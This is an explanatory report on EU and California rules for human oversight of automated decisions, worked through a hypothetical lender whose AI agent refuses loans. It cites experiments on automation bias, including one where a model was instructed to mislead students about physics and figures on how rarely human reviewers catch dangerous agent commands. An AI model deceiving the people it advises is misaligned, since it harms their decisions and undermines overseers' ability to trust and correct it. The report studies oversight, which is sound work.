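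Two earlier psychology studies, from 2000 and 2021, found that people could judge the quality of human advisers even without feedback, for instance by noticing a bad adviser's wild guesses. Jones and colleagues suggest that a model's fluent explanations may hide such clues. Across all conditions, students changed 42% of their answers after conversations but only 17% after bare hints.

The study tested students discussing physics with a model instructed to mislead them, so its results may not apply to loan officers. But its finding about feedback points to a problem for the lender. Officers learn within months whether an approved applicant repays, but they almost never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. C could therefore wrongly refuse applicants for years without its overseers having a reason to trust it less.

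Better interface design might help people catch errors, but the evidence is mixed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, varied how finely an AI's advice was broken down and whether it came with an explanation in words. People accepted 67.8% of correct advice and overrode 43.8% of incorrect advice with one version of the interface, compared with 77.4% and 35.4% with another. Richer interfaces made people trust the advice more but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

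In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Participants who instead answered parts of the question themselves, without seeing the model's answers, did not show the same over-reliance. An officer could similarly type in the income from the payslip before the screen shows the figure that subsystem A extracted.

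### What people approve when an agent asks

Companies that sell AI agents can observe how users oversee those agents outside the laboratory. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission before most actions by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's engineers describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

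A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are fatigued, because most requests are harmless. In the lender's example, 4% of C's refusals are wrongful, so a perfect reviewer would confirm 96% of all refusals, and a reviewer who never looked would confirm 100%. An authority could hardly tell the two reviewers apart by their approval rates, and would need to know how often each one catches a wrongful refusal.

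Anthropic tested whether human overseers catch errors, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, and a human check after the classifier would have caught six more.

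Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with the classifier. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but they knew they were being evaluated, though not what for. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and the user usually has an opinion about a plan. Some users who reject a plan may only have changed their minds, but the contrast with permission requests suggests that people scrutinize a few meaningful decisions more closely than hundreds of small ones.

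Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which people interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

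People most often interrupted agents to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. People therefore do correct agents, but the data don't show how many errors went unnoticed. Programmers also have an advantage over loan officers in catching errors, because a faulty program often fails in front of them.

### The lender's figures with less reliable reviewers

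The earlier calculation assumed that reviewers would catch 45 of the 72 wrongful refusals each day, or 62.5%. The table replaces that rate with rates from the experiments. The experimental tasks differ too much from reading payslips for the resulting figures to be forecasts, but the figures show how much the calculation depends on the assumed rate.

| Source of the rate | Share of errors that people rejected | Wrongful refusals stopped, out of 72 |
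|---|---|---|
| Earlier assumption | 62.5% | 45 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, less trusting group | 43.8% | 32 |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, model's answers visible | 39% | 28 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, more trusting group | 35.4% | 25 |
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 13.6% | 10 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more requests | about 5% | 4 |

The less trusting group's result looks the best of those in the experiments, but that group also rejected 32.2% of correct advice. At that rate, the lender's reviewers would reverse about 556 of C's 1,728 correct refusals and lend to people who probably could not repay.

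An authority that used only a checklist for Article 14 of the AI Act might accept any row of the table, but Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. Suppose the lender accepts at most 100 wrongful refusals per 10,000 applications, and C alone makes 120. Reviewers who catch 35.4% of them reduce the number to 78. Reviewers who catch 13.6% leave 104, so the lender is not allowed to let C refuse loans with only their review. The limit on delegation is therefore stricter when overseers catch fewer errors, but only if somebody measures how many they catch.

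### The duty to make overseers aware

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find nothing in the legislative history that explains why it names only this one.

Their main criticism is that the duty falls on the provider, when it should fall on the deployer or on both. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training, working conditions and accountability, which also cause automation bias. If the lender bought C from a software company, the company could put a warning on every page while the lender gave each officer 300 refusals a day and a bonus for speed.

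Laux and Ruschemeier propose to close this gap by interpretation. They argue that the deployer's duties under Article 26(2) plausibly include making overseers aware of automation bias. They also argue that the provider must do more than put a notice in the manual, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and the provider therefore has to find out whether its measures work.

The duty could also lead overseers to reject correct results. A provider worried about liability might design a screen that casts doubt on every result, since the Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. The lender would then pay for needless reversals, and some applicants would receive loans they could not afford. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have accepted this because a human still makes the decision, even when wrongly overruling a machine.

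Proving a breach is even harder. When an officer confirms the refusal of the applicant whose €3,200 became €320, the cause could be automation bias, or the officer could have opened the payslip and misread it too. Psychologists establish a bias from many decisions, usually in an experiment, and re-creating the lender's working day for a court would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the parties to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the records. If an officer had confirmed 200 refusals in ten minutes, an expert could reasonably conclude from the log that nobody had compared the documents.

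An expert must also know what the right decision would have been. If a payslip was misread, the expert can check the payslip. Fairness is harder to judge. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier work, a provider of hiring software promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The software then selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. The overseer sees the shortfall, considers the process fair anyway and lets the result stand. EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio, so it is unclear whether the overseer relied too much on the machine or made a defensible judgement.

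Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including all relevant biases. Providers, and ideally deployers too, would then have to keep up with experiments like those described above. Testing each oversight arrangement would provide the best evidence, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies want to impose the cost of doing so for every high-risk system.

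### The objection that overseers legitimise delegation

Some critics argue that oversight rules help justify delegation instead of limiting it. The Finnish legal scholar Riikka Koulu observed in *Proceduralizing Control and Discretion* (2020) that human oversight appeals to lawmakers because it is easy to prescribe and see. She warned that it could become an empty procedure that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights.

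In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight the policies assign to them. He also argued that because the policies assume people can, agencies adopt faulty or controversial algorithms that they would otherwise have had to defend on their merits.

The lender's board hesitates to let C refuse loans because C makes mistakes. According to the objection, the board agrees only because an officer can override every refusal, yet the officer catches few of the mistakes. When a newspaper reports the case of the missing zero, the lender says that a member of staff should have noticed. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, as part of a car absorbs the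 force of a crash.

The later experiments support the first step of Green's argument in many settings, but not all. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions drivers who took over from autonomous cars in time and child welfare workers who corrected bad algorithmic advice. Both groups had information of their own, since the drivers could see the road and the workers knew the families. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that at the start of their first two experiments, before the model had a track record, students who were confident of their answers followed it less often when it argued for a falsehood (57%) than for the truth (84%).

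The second step has less direct evidence. The Japanese study of care plans suggests that promising human involvement makes AI more acceptable to the public, but none of these experiments measured whether a board automates more because an overseer is available. This effect is still plausible, and it would mean that Article 14 sometimes increases delegation. As for blame, the lender cannot transfer its duties under the AI Act to the officer, although it can still fire the officer.

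### Conditions for oversight that works

Green proposes moving the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification through a democratic process. During the negotiations on the Act, the economist Johannes Walter (2023) made the narrower demand that organisations use human monitors only where their efficacy "is proven for a given case".

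Such a rule would limit delegation much more clearly than Article 14 does. Unless the lender could show that its officers catch C's errors, it could not cite their oversight as a reason to let C refuse loans. The lender has to describe its oversight measures in its fundamental rights assessment, but it does not have to prove that they work. Green's democratic review suits a public agency better than a private lender, whose case a regulator would presumably have to review instead.

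Others would rather improve the overseers. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab's summary of the Joint Research Centre's own experiment, recommends training, clear guidelines on when to override, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data that show decision-makers their own performance and possible biases. The last recommendation best fits the finding on feedback. The lender could run AESIA's forced-error tests and tell each officer the same day which errors they had missed. It could also keep review sessions short, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer commands as the number of requests grew.

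Training about bias has had modest effects. Wilson and colleagues found that people chose candidates who did not fit common racial stereotypes 13% more often if they first took a test of their unconscious associations. Laux and Ruschemeier note that psychologists still dispute how well that test predicts behaviour. The test also would not help anyone spot numerical errors, such as a missing zero.

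Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), set out four conditions that an effective overseer has to meet. For the loan officer, they would mean roughly this:

- Causal power: the officer can stop or reverse a refusal before it does harm.
- Epistemic access: the officer can see the payslip, A's figure and how C used it, and understands them.
- Self-control: the officer is alert enough to act on what the screen shows.
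- Fitting intentions: the officer wants to find wrongful refusals, and does not merely want to clear the queue.

An override button provides only the first condition. A better screen may provide the second, but the third depends on hours and workload, and the fourth on what the lender rewards. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so they might have met the first three conditions but not the fourth.

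The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar approach in its 2025 paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. It says effective oversight requires that the overseer have the means to intervene, access to information, the freedom to override the system and suitable intentions, and it warns against assuming that a person's presence is itself a safeguard. The paper is guidance and does not bind the lender, but a lender that followed it would have to give its officers time to read each payslip and no reason to hurry. At five minutes a file, an officer can check 72 refusals a day.

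## Decisions that may not rest on a machine's output alone

A few provisions of the AI Act forbid organisations to act on a machine's output alone, and Article 22 of the GDPR applies a similar prohibition to most of the important decisions about individuals, including decisions on loans. These prohibitions are counterexamples to Premise 1 of the argument that the rules set no limit, according to which all the rules prescribe steps and not who must decide. Article 14 of the AI Act does fit the premise, because it generally leaves open whether a person or a machine makes a decision, as long as people can oversee the machine.

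### What the AI Act reserves for people

Most of these provisions concern remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database.

| Provision | Rule | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(5) | A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 5(3) | No decision with an adverse legal effect on a person may rest solely on a match that police obtain in real time | 2 February 2025 |
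| Article 26(10) | Police may not base such a decision solely on a match obtained later, for instance from recorded footage | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 5(1)(d) | Nobody may use AI to predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits | 2 February 2025 |

Article 14(5), which the amendments of July 2026 left unchanged, has the most exact wording. It requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose a stadium uses cameras to look for banned fans, as other laws allow. If comparing two faces takes a minute, two employees can confirm 360 matches in six hours, and the stadium may not act on more than that, however accurate the system is. The rule limits delegation by making people review every match, much as a club might require its treasurer to read every invoice.

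The two-person rule has a wide exception. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can cause people to lose their liberty or refuge. Police must still comply with Articles 5(3) and 26(10), but an asylum office exempted by national law is restrained only by the general oversight duty and data protection law.

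Articles 5(3) and 26(10) are less exact because they depend on the word "solely". If a facial recognition system matches a wanted man, and an officer stops him and checks his identity card, the arrest rests on more than the match. If the officer only glances at the two photographs the system has already compared, it is doubtful whether that adds anything. Police also need permission from a court or an independent authority for each real-time use, though in urgent cases they may start first and request it within 24 hours.

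Article 5(1)(d) bans crime predictions that a system makes only from a person's profile, even if a detective approves each result. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The detective therefore has to start with evidence, such as a fingerprint, before using the system.

The statement that AI should not replace judges appears only in the preamble to the EU AI Act. According to recital 61, AI may support judges, but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own. The binding text classifies AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, but does not ban it. If a country let software decide small claims, the stronger objection would be based on the right to a hearing before an independent tribunal.

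These provisions refute Premise 1 as a general statement about the AI Act, but they do not help the loan applicant. Subsystem B predicts whether people will repay, and failing to repay a loan is not normally a crime. The two-person rule does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, so the lender may use software to compare an applicant's selfie with their passport photo.

### The prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR

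The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and covers the lender now, whatever happens to the timetable of the AI Act. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. (Police work comes under a separate EU directive, which has a similar rule.)

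In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, although the wording could suggest that applicants have to invoke this right before it protects them. The lender therefore breaks it by making such a decision without a valid exception, even if no applicant objects.

In the lender's original set-up, the loan officer can override agent C but does not have to open any file. This might satisfy the most generous reading of Article 14 of the AI Act. But under Article 22 of the GDPR, each refusal that nobody examines is still a solely automated decision, because the officer's unused power to override played no part in it.

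Article 22 applies to approvals as well as refusals, because it is not limited to unfavourable decisions and a loan contract has legal effects on the borrower. The lender needs 25 reviewers to read all 1,800 refusals a day, but C would still decide the other 4,200 applications alone. To keep all 6,000 decisions outside Article 22, the lender would need the 83 reviewers from the earlier calculation.

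### The three exceptions

The lender can avoid hiring 83 reviewers if its decisions fall under one of the exceptions in Article 22(2).

The first exception covers decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person concerned. In 2018 the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, endorsed guidelines that require an organisation to consider whether a less intrusive method would be effective. If it would, solely automated decisions are not necessary. According to the guidelines, however, a very large number of applications can make routine human involvement impractical.

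Oddly, this makes the exception easier to use for organisations that delegate more decisions. A credit union with 50 applications a day will find it hard to argue that it needs C to decide alone, since one officer can read them all in about four hours. A bank with 6,000 has a better argument. It could still hire 83 people to read them, but the guidelines do not specify when an expensive alternative stops being realistic.

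The second exception covers decisions authorised by EU or national law, so a lender can't create it for itself. The law must also protect the people concerned. The GDPR's preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example.

The third is explicit consent, which must be freely given. If applicants have to accept C's decision or go without a loan, their consent is probably not free. The lender could instead offer a choice between an immediate answer from C and an answer from an officer the next day. If a tenth of applicants chose the officer, about eight reviewers could handle the work with a little overtime.

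For decisions based on contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives people at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. A human therefore reviews the decision only after it is made, and only on request. If 5% of the 1,800 people refused each day ask for a review, and each review takes 20 minutes, the lender needs five officers. For exceptions based on law, that law must provide the safeguards.

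The practical effect of Article 22 on this lender depends heavily on the meaning of "necessary". The lender needs five officers if the contract exception applies and 83 if no exception does.

Article 22(4) adds a stricter condition for sensitive data, such as information on health, religion or trade union membership. C may base its decision on such data only if the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. A bank statement can easily contain payments to a clinic or a union, so the lender would do well to have subsystem A leave them out.

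### How a score became a decision

A lender might try to escape Article 22 by having a credit agency calculate the score and then making the decision itself, so that each company can say it did only part of the job. The Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023.

SCHUFA is Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank refused a loan to a person whom the Court calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA for information about the data it held and asked it to delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions themselves. When Hesse's data protection authority took no further action, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which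 referred the question to the Court.

The Court of Justice took the three conditions of Article 22(1) in turn:

- There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly, so that it can include the calculation of someone's creditworthiness as a probability.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the probability by profiling, so this condition was easy to meet.
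- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led the bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The score itself therefore affected the applicant significantly.

The Court then considered what would follow if the score counted only as preparation and the bank's refusal as the decision. Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, so OQ could not use the GDPR's special right to information about automated decisions against the agency. OQ would have to ask the bank, but banks generally do not know how the agency calculates its scores. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and refused to let companies create it by dividing the work between them.

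The Court therefore held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The agency then needs one of the three exceptions. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

The reasoning protects applicants well, but it is awkward for the agency, because whether a score of 41 counts as a decision can depend on how much weight the bank gives it. The agency has to know how its customers use its scores before it can tell whether it is complying with the law. The alternative would have been worse, because any company could have avoided Article 22 by buying its scores elsewhere.

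If the lender buys B's scores from an agency, the judgment applies almost directly. If B is the lender's own software, no second company is involved, so the applicant can hold the lender responsible for the whole process. The judgment is harder to apply to subsystem A, which reads an income from a payslip and does not assess the applicant. Its output therefore looks less like a decision, even though a missing zero in that output settled the outcome.

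### An explanation that reveals the missing zero

The right to contest a refusal is of little use to applicants who do not know why C refused them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice set out what information people may request. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she could not afford it. She wanted an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check.

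Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A detailed list of every step is not enough, and neither is a complex formula, which few people could understand. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

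If an applicant's monthly income of €3,200 was recorded as €320, an explanation of the refusal might read: "We used a monthly income of €320. With an income above €1,500, we would have approved the loan." The applicant knows what their payslip says, so they would see the error at once, at least as quickly as an expert in machine learning could.

A company may object that the explanation would expose trade secrets. It must then give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests. It cannot simply refuse, as SCHUFA had done.

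This right applies only when a decision is solely automated, so if an officer has a meaningful part in the refusal, the applicant may lose the right to learn about C's logic, though not the general right to see the data. Directive (EU) 2023/2225 largely fills this gap for consumer loans. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. It gives consumers a right to an explanation and a human review whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a person made the final decision.

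### Meaningful human involvement

A lender that does not qualify for an exception must give a person a real part in each decision. The 2018 guidelines require more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies a machine's results without any actual influence on them does not have a real part in the decision.

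For C's refusals, meaningful involvement requires roughly the following:

- The officer acts before the letter goes out. A review after a complaint is human intervention under Article 22(3), and does not change how the lender made the original decision.
- The officer looks at this applicant's file. Reading a sample of other people's files may improve C, but it gives nobody a part in this decision.
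- The officer can see the payslip, may approve the loan and has time to judge the case, as effective oversight also requires. One officer with 1,800 refusals and six working hours has 12 seconds for each.

Courts have examined whether a company's description of its own process is accurate. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered how Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as solely automated.

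Arrangements that work well under Article 14 of the AI Act may therefore fail here. If software flags 300 doubtful refusals and four reviewers read them, those 300 applicants get a human decision, but the other 1,500 get a solely automated one, however well the software chose the files.

### Officers who reverse 0%, 2% and 20% of refusals

An authority with little time might start with the share of C's refusals that the officers reverse. Suppose C makes 1,800 refusals a day, 72 of them wrongful, and the lender claims that officers examine every one. Each reversal rate fits a good process and a bad one:

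| Refusals reversed | The involvement might be meaningful | It might be a token gesture |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (none) | The officers check every document but miss the errors | The officers click "confirm" without opening the files |
| 2% (36 a day) | The officers read every file and find half of the wrongful refusals | They open only the files of 36 people who telephoned, and nobody reads the other 1,764 |
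| 20% (360 a day) | The officers read every file and judge career breaks more generously than C does | A second program selects 360 refusals to reverse, and the officers confirm its choice |

A reversal rate of 0% is the most suspicious, but only if the number of files is large. C's refusals are wrongful in 4% of cases, so the chance that a batch of 20 contains no wrongful refusal is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. An officer who reverses none of the 20 may have done a perfect job. For 200 refusals the chance is about 1 in 3,500, so an officer who reverses none is almost certainly missing errors. That officer might still be reading each file but trusting C too much. It is hard to say whether careful reading with no influence on any result counts as involvement, but the guidelines' phrase "actual influence" suggests that it does not.

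If officers reverse 2% of refusals, the authority has to know which ones they reversed. An officer who reversed every fiftieth refusal without reviewing the case would also reverse 36 a day, but only one or two of those 36 refusals would have been wrongful.

At most 72 of the 360 reversals can correct a wrongful refusal, so at least 288 loans go to people whom C was right to refuse. The 20% reversal rate looks like vigorous independence, but this is bad lending and may harm the borrowers. It does not breach Article 22, which requires a person to take part in the decision but does not require that person to be right. However, if the second program chose all 360 reversals, there is still no human decision.

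As in a dispute over automation bias, the authority would learn more from the log than from the rate, especially about whether officers ever changed a result after viewing the payslip. It could also ask the lender for a forced-error test. The lender has the burden of proof because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply.

*SCHUFA* adds a complication if B's score comes from a credit agency. At a 2% reversal rate, 98% of the refusals stand, which is close to the "almost all cases" in the judgment. That is weak evidence that the lender "draws strongly" on the score, because two competent people who assess the same applicant should usually agree without copying each other. But the lender could still draw strongly on the score even if its officers read every file, and the Court did not define the phrase. A better test than the reversal rate would be whether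 a low score leads to refusal even when something in the file contradicts it, such as a payslip for €3,200.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would change Article 22 in two ways. (The AI Act amendments adopted in July 2026 came from a separate proposal.) The first change would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make such decisions. This would matter less than it seems, because after *SCHUFA* the article already works as a prohibition with exceptions.

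The second change would make the contract exception apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by a machine alone. The credit union with 50 applications a day could then let C decide them all, even though its one officer has time to read them. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as jobs and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

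The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, first dropped the changes to Article 22 and then brought back part of them. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed that a compromise text circulated early in the year left them out. In April, the Council's presidency reinstated an amendment, according to an explanatory note in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The amendment kept the prohibition, the right not to be subject to such decisions and the three exceptions as they are in the GDPR, but moved the Commission's point about contracts to recital 38 of the preamble.

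The version of that recital in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, states that an organisation may use solely automated processing even if a human could also take the decision. Where several automated solutions are equally effective, the organisation should use the least intrusive one. The lender would therefore compare C with other automated systems and would no longer have to justify using it instead of an officer. The draft retains the right to human intervention.

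Moving the point to a recital weakens it only slightly. Recital 38 would help interpret "necessary", a vague word in a binding article, and a court deciding whether C's decisions were "necessary" would very probably consult it. The court could still hold that the word must have some meaning, and reject automation that only saves the lender a little money. Recital 61 of the AI Act, by contrast, cannot stop a country from using an automated judge, because no article of the Act contains such a ban for the recital to interpret.

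The legal scholar Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticises the Council from the opposite side to EDRi. He objects that it is cutting back the reforms in the binding text and expanding the recitals, which leaves more to the regulators whose strict interpretations made reform necessary. Both sides have reason to be dissatisfied with Article 22. The prohibition survives, as EDRi wanted, but it is easier to avoid, and businesses that avoid it this way cannot be sure that their approach will be upheld.

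The next draft left the wording on Article 22 unchanged, according to a June note in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). *Digital Omnibus*, by the trade association AAVIT, reports that the Council was due to agree its position at the end of June, but that Germany and seven other states asked for more time. The governments reached agreement on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers their decisions on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but does not mention Article 22, so the June wording is the best available guide to the Council's view.

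Parliament has been slower. In June, a joint draft report by two of its committees largely preserved safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But in early October the camps in Parliament were still far apart, Ströbele Romero reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Final negotiations between the institutions can begin only when Parliament has agreed its position, which it had not done by late October. Until a new law is in force, the present Article 22 applies, and its question about necessity remains unresolved.

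If recital 38 becomes law in its June wording, the lender could rely on the contract exception much more safely. It would need about five officers to handle contested refusals, instead of 83 to handle all applicants. This change to the preamble would remove most of the limit that data protection law places on C.

### California's rules on replacing human decisions

California regulates similar decisions without prohibiting them. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decisions cover technology that processes personal information and replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant matters, such as jobs, housing, healthcare and lending. The agency's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

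Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who reads each payslip and could approve the loan would meet this test however often they reverse the output, but one who only clicks "confirm" would not.

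A business whose process fails the test may still let the machine decide, but it has to notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and generally let them opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. An employer, for example, could delegate every promotion decision to software if it gave the required information and had such a reviewer hear appeals. In the EU, the employer would first have to qualify for one of the three exceptions.

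California also considered a rule closer to *SCHUFA*. An earlier draft covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, so using a score could have made a business subject to the regulations even if a person made the decision. The agency removed that part in 2025. The final rules would barely affect the lender anyway, because California's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, and that law covers most of what a lender collects from loan applicants.

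## Where one AI system ends and another begins

In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice refused to let a credit agency and a bank avoid the GDPR by treating the agency's score as mere preparation for the bank's decision. The AI Act raises a similar problem because its high-risk duties apply to "an AI system". The lender has three subsystems, and a provider could try to avoid those duties by splitting a decision into parts that each look too minor to regulate.

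Where the boundary lies can determine whether agent C may refuse loans alone. Suppose the lender again accepts at most 100 wrongful refusals per 10,000 applications. C makes 120, 40 of them because subsystem A misread a document. If A belongs to the same system, the lender must count all 120, and C fails. If A is a separate system, the lender might test only B and C with correct figures, count 80 wrongful refusals and argue that C passes. An authority could reply that wrong input is a foreseeable risk for B and C anyway.

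### Classification by intended purpose

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. AI in regulated products qualifies if the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. AI also qualifies through Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, but only the uses listed under each area count. Point 5(b), for example, lists evaluating people's creditworthiness and establishing their credit score.

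A system's class depends on its intended purpose, not on its technique or the number of decisions it makes. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that the provider must classify the system before selling it or putting it into service, so the lender can't run C for a year and then classify it by its behaviour.

The software must also be an AI system, meaning it infers from its input how to produce an output. A fixed rule written by a programmer, such as "refuse if the income is below €1,000", probably does not qualify. The program that compares payslips with bank statements may therefore fall outside the Act altogether if it only subtracts one figure from another.

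The Commission also excludes from point 5(b) systems that assess only companies and systems solely for loans it considers non-essential, such as travel loans. A provider that relies on the second exclusion must show the authority that its system has no other purpose. The lender in the example makes ordinary consumer loans, so neither exclusion applies.

### The four exceptions

Under Article 6(3), a provider may treat a system as not high-risk, even though its use is in Annex III, if the system performs one of four kinds of task. Applied to loans, the European Commission's explanations come to roughly this:

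- A narrow procedural task: software sorts an applicant's files into payslips, bank statements and identity documents, and marks exact duplicates. It would lose the exception if it labelled some documents less useful than others, because that is a judgement about their value.
- Improving finished human work: an officer has refused a loan and drafted the letter, and software makes the letter clearer. Software that decided the applicant should get the loan after all would be replacing the officer's work.
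- Detecting patterns in past decisions: software reports that officers have refused more self-employed applicants than in earlier years. This may lead to a different decision in a particular case, but only after a person has properly reviewed it.
- A preparatory task: software finds the lending rules that apply to self-employed applicants. If it recommended refusing one of them, it would be taking part in the assessment.

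A system needs to meet only one exception, and the provider need not prove separately that the system is harmless. But the Commission wants the exceptions interpreted narrowly, in line with their purpose, which is to exempt systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exception. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation or reliability. Predicting whether people will repay a loan meets this definition, but sorting them by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

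A hiring system can be high-risk because it profiles someone other than the applicant. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions, so it could qualify for the exception for detecting patterns. But it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

Providers assess for themselves whether their systems are exempt. Before marketing an exempt system or putting it into service, the provider must record the system's purpose, the exception that applies and why the system does no profiling, and must register it in an EU database. Neither the provider nor the deployer then has any of the high-risk duties for that system, including those on residual risk and human oversight. An authority can overrule the provider, and can impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

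### Human involvement and split systems

In its draft guidelines on classification, published on 19 May 2026, the European Commission states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" under Annex III, because it does not change what a system is for.

Human involvement can still matter for the exceptions, since it may help show how limited the system's task is. In the Commission's examples, software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits can be exempt, because the official must review the relevant information before deciding. A chatbot that answers the official's legal questions about a particular applicant is high-risk because its answers materially influence the final decision, even though the official remains responsible for it.

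The European Commission treats split systems more strictly. It classifies several AI systems as one if they form part of a larger system and their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". A module then loses any exception it would have had on its own. The same applies to agents whose linked actions jointly serve a high-risk purpose. The law firm Gowling WLG concludes that companies must assess multi-agent arrangements "end-to-end".

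Only "genuinely separable" parts stay outside. They must do strictly procedural or preparatory work, and must not structure or feed outputs that materially influence how someone examines an individual case. Software that only assigns files to officers would probably qualify. Software that manages complaints after a loan decision is also outside the credit entry, provided it does not reassess the applicant's creditworthiness.

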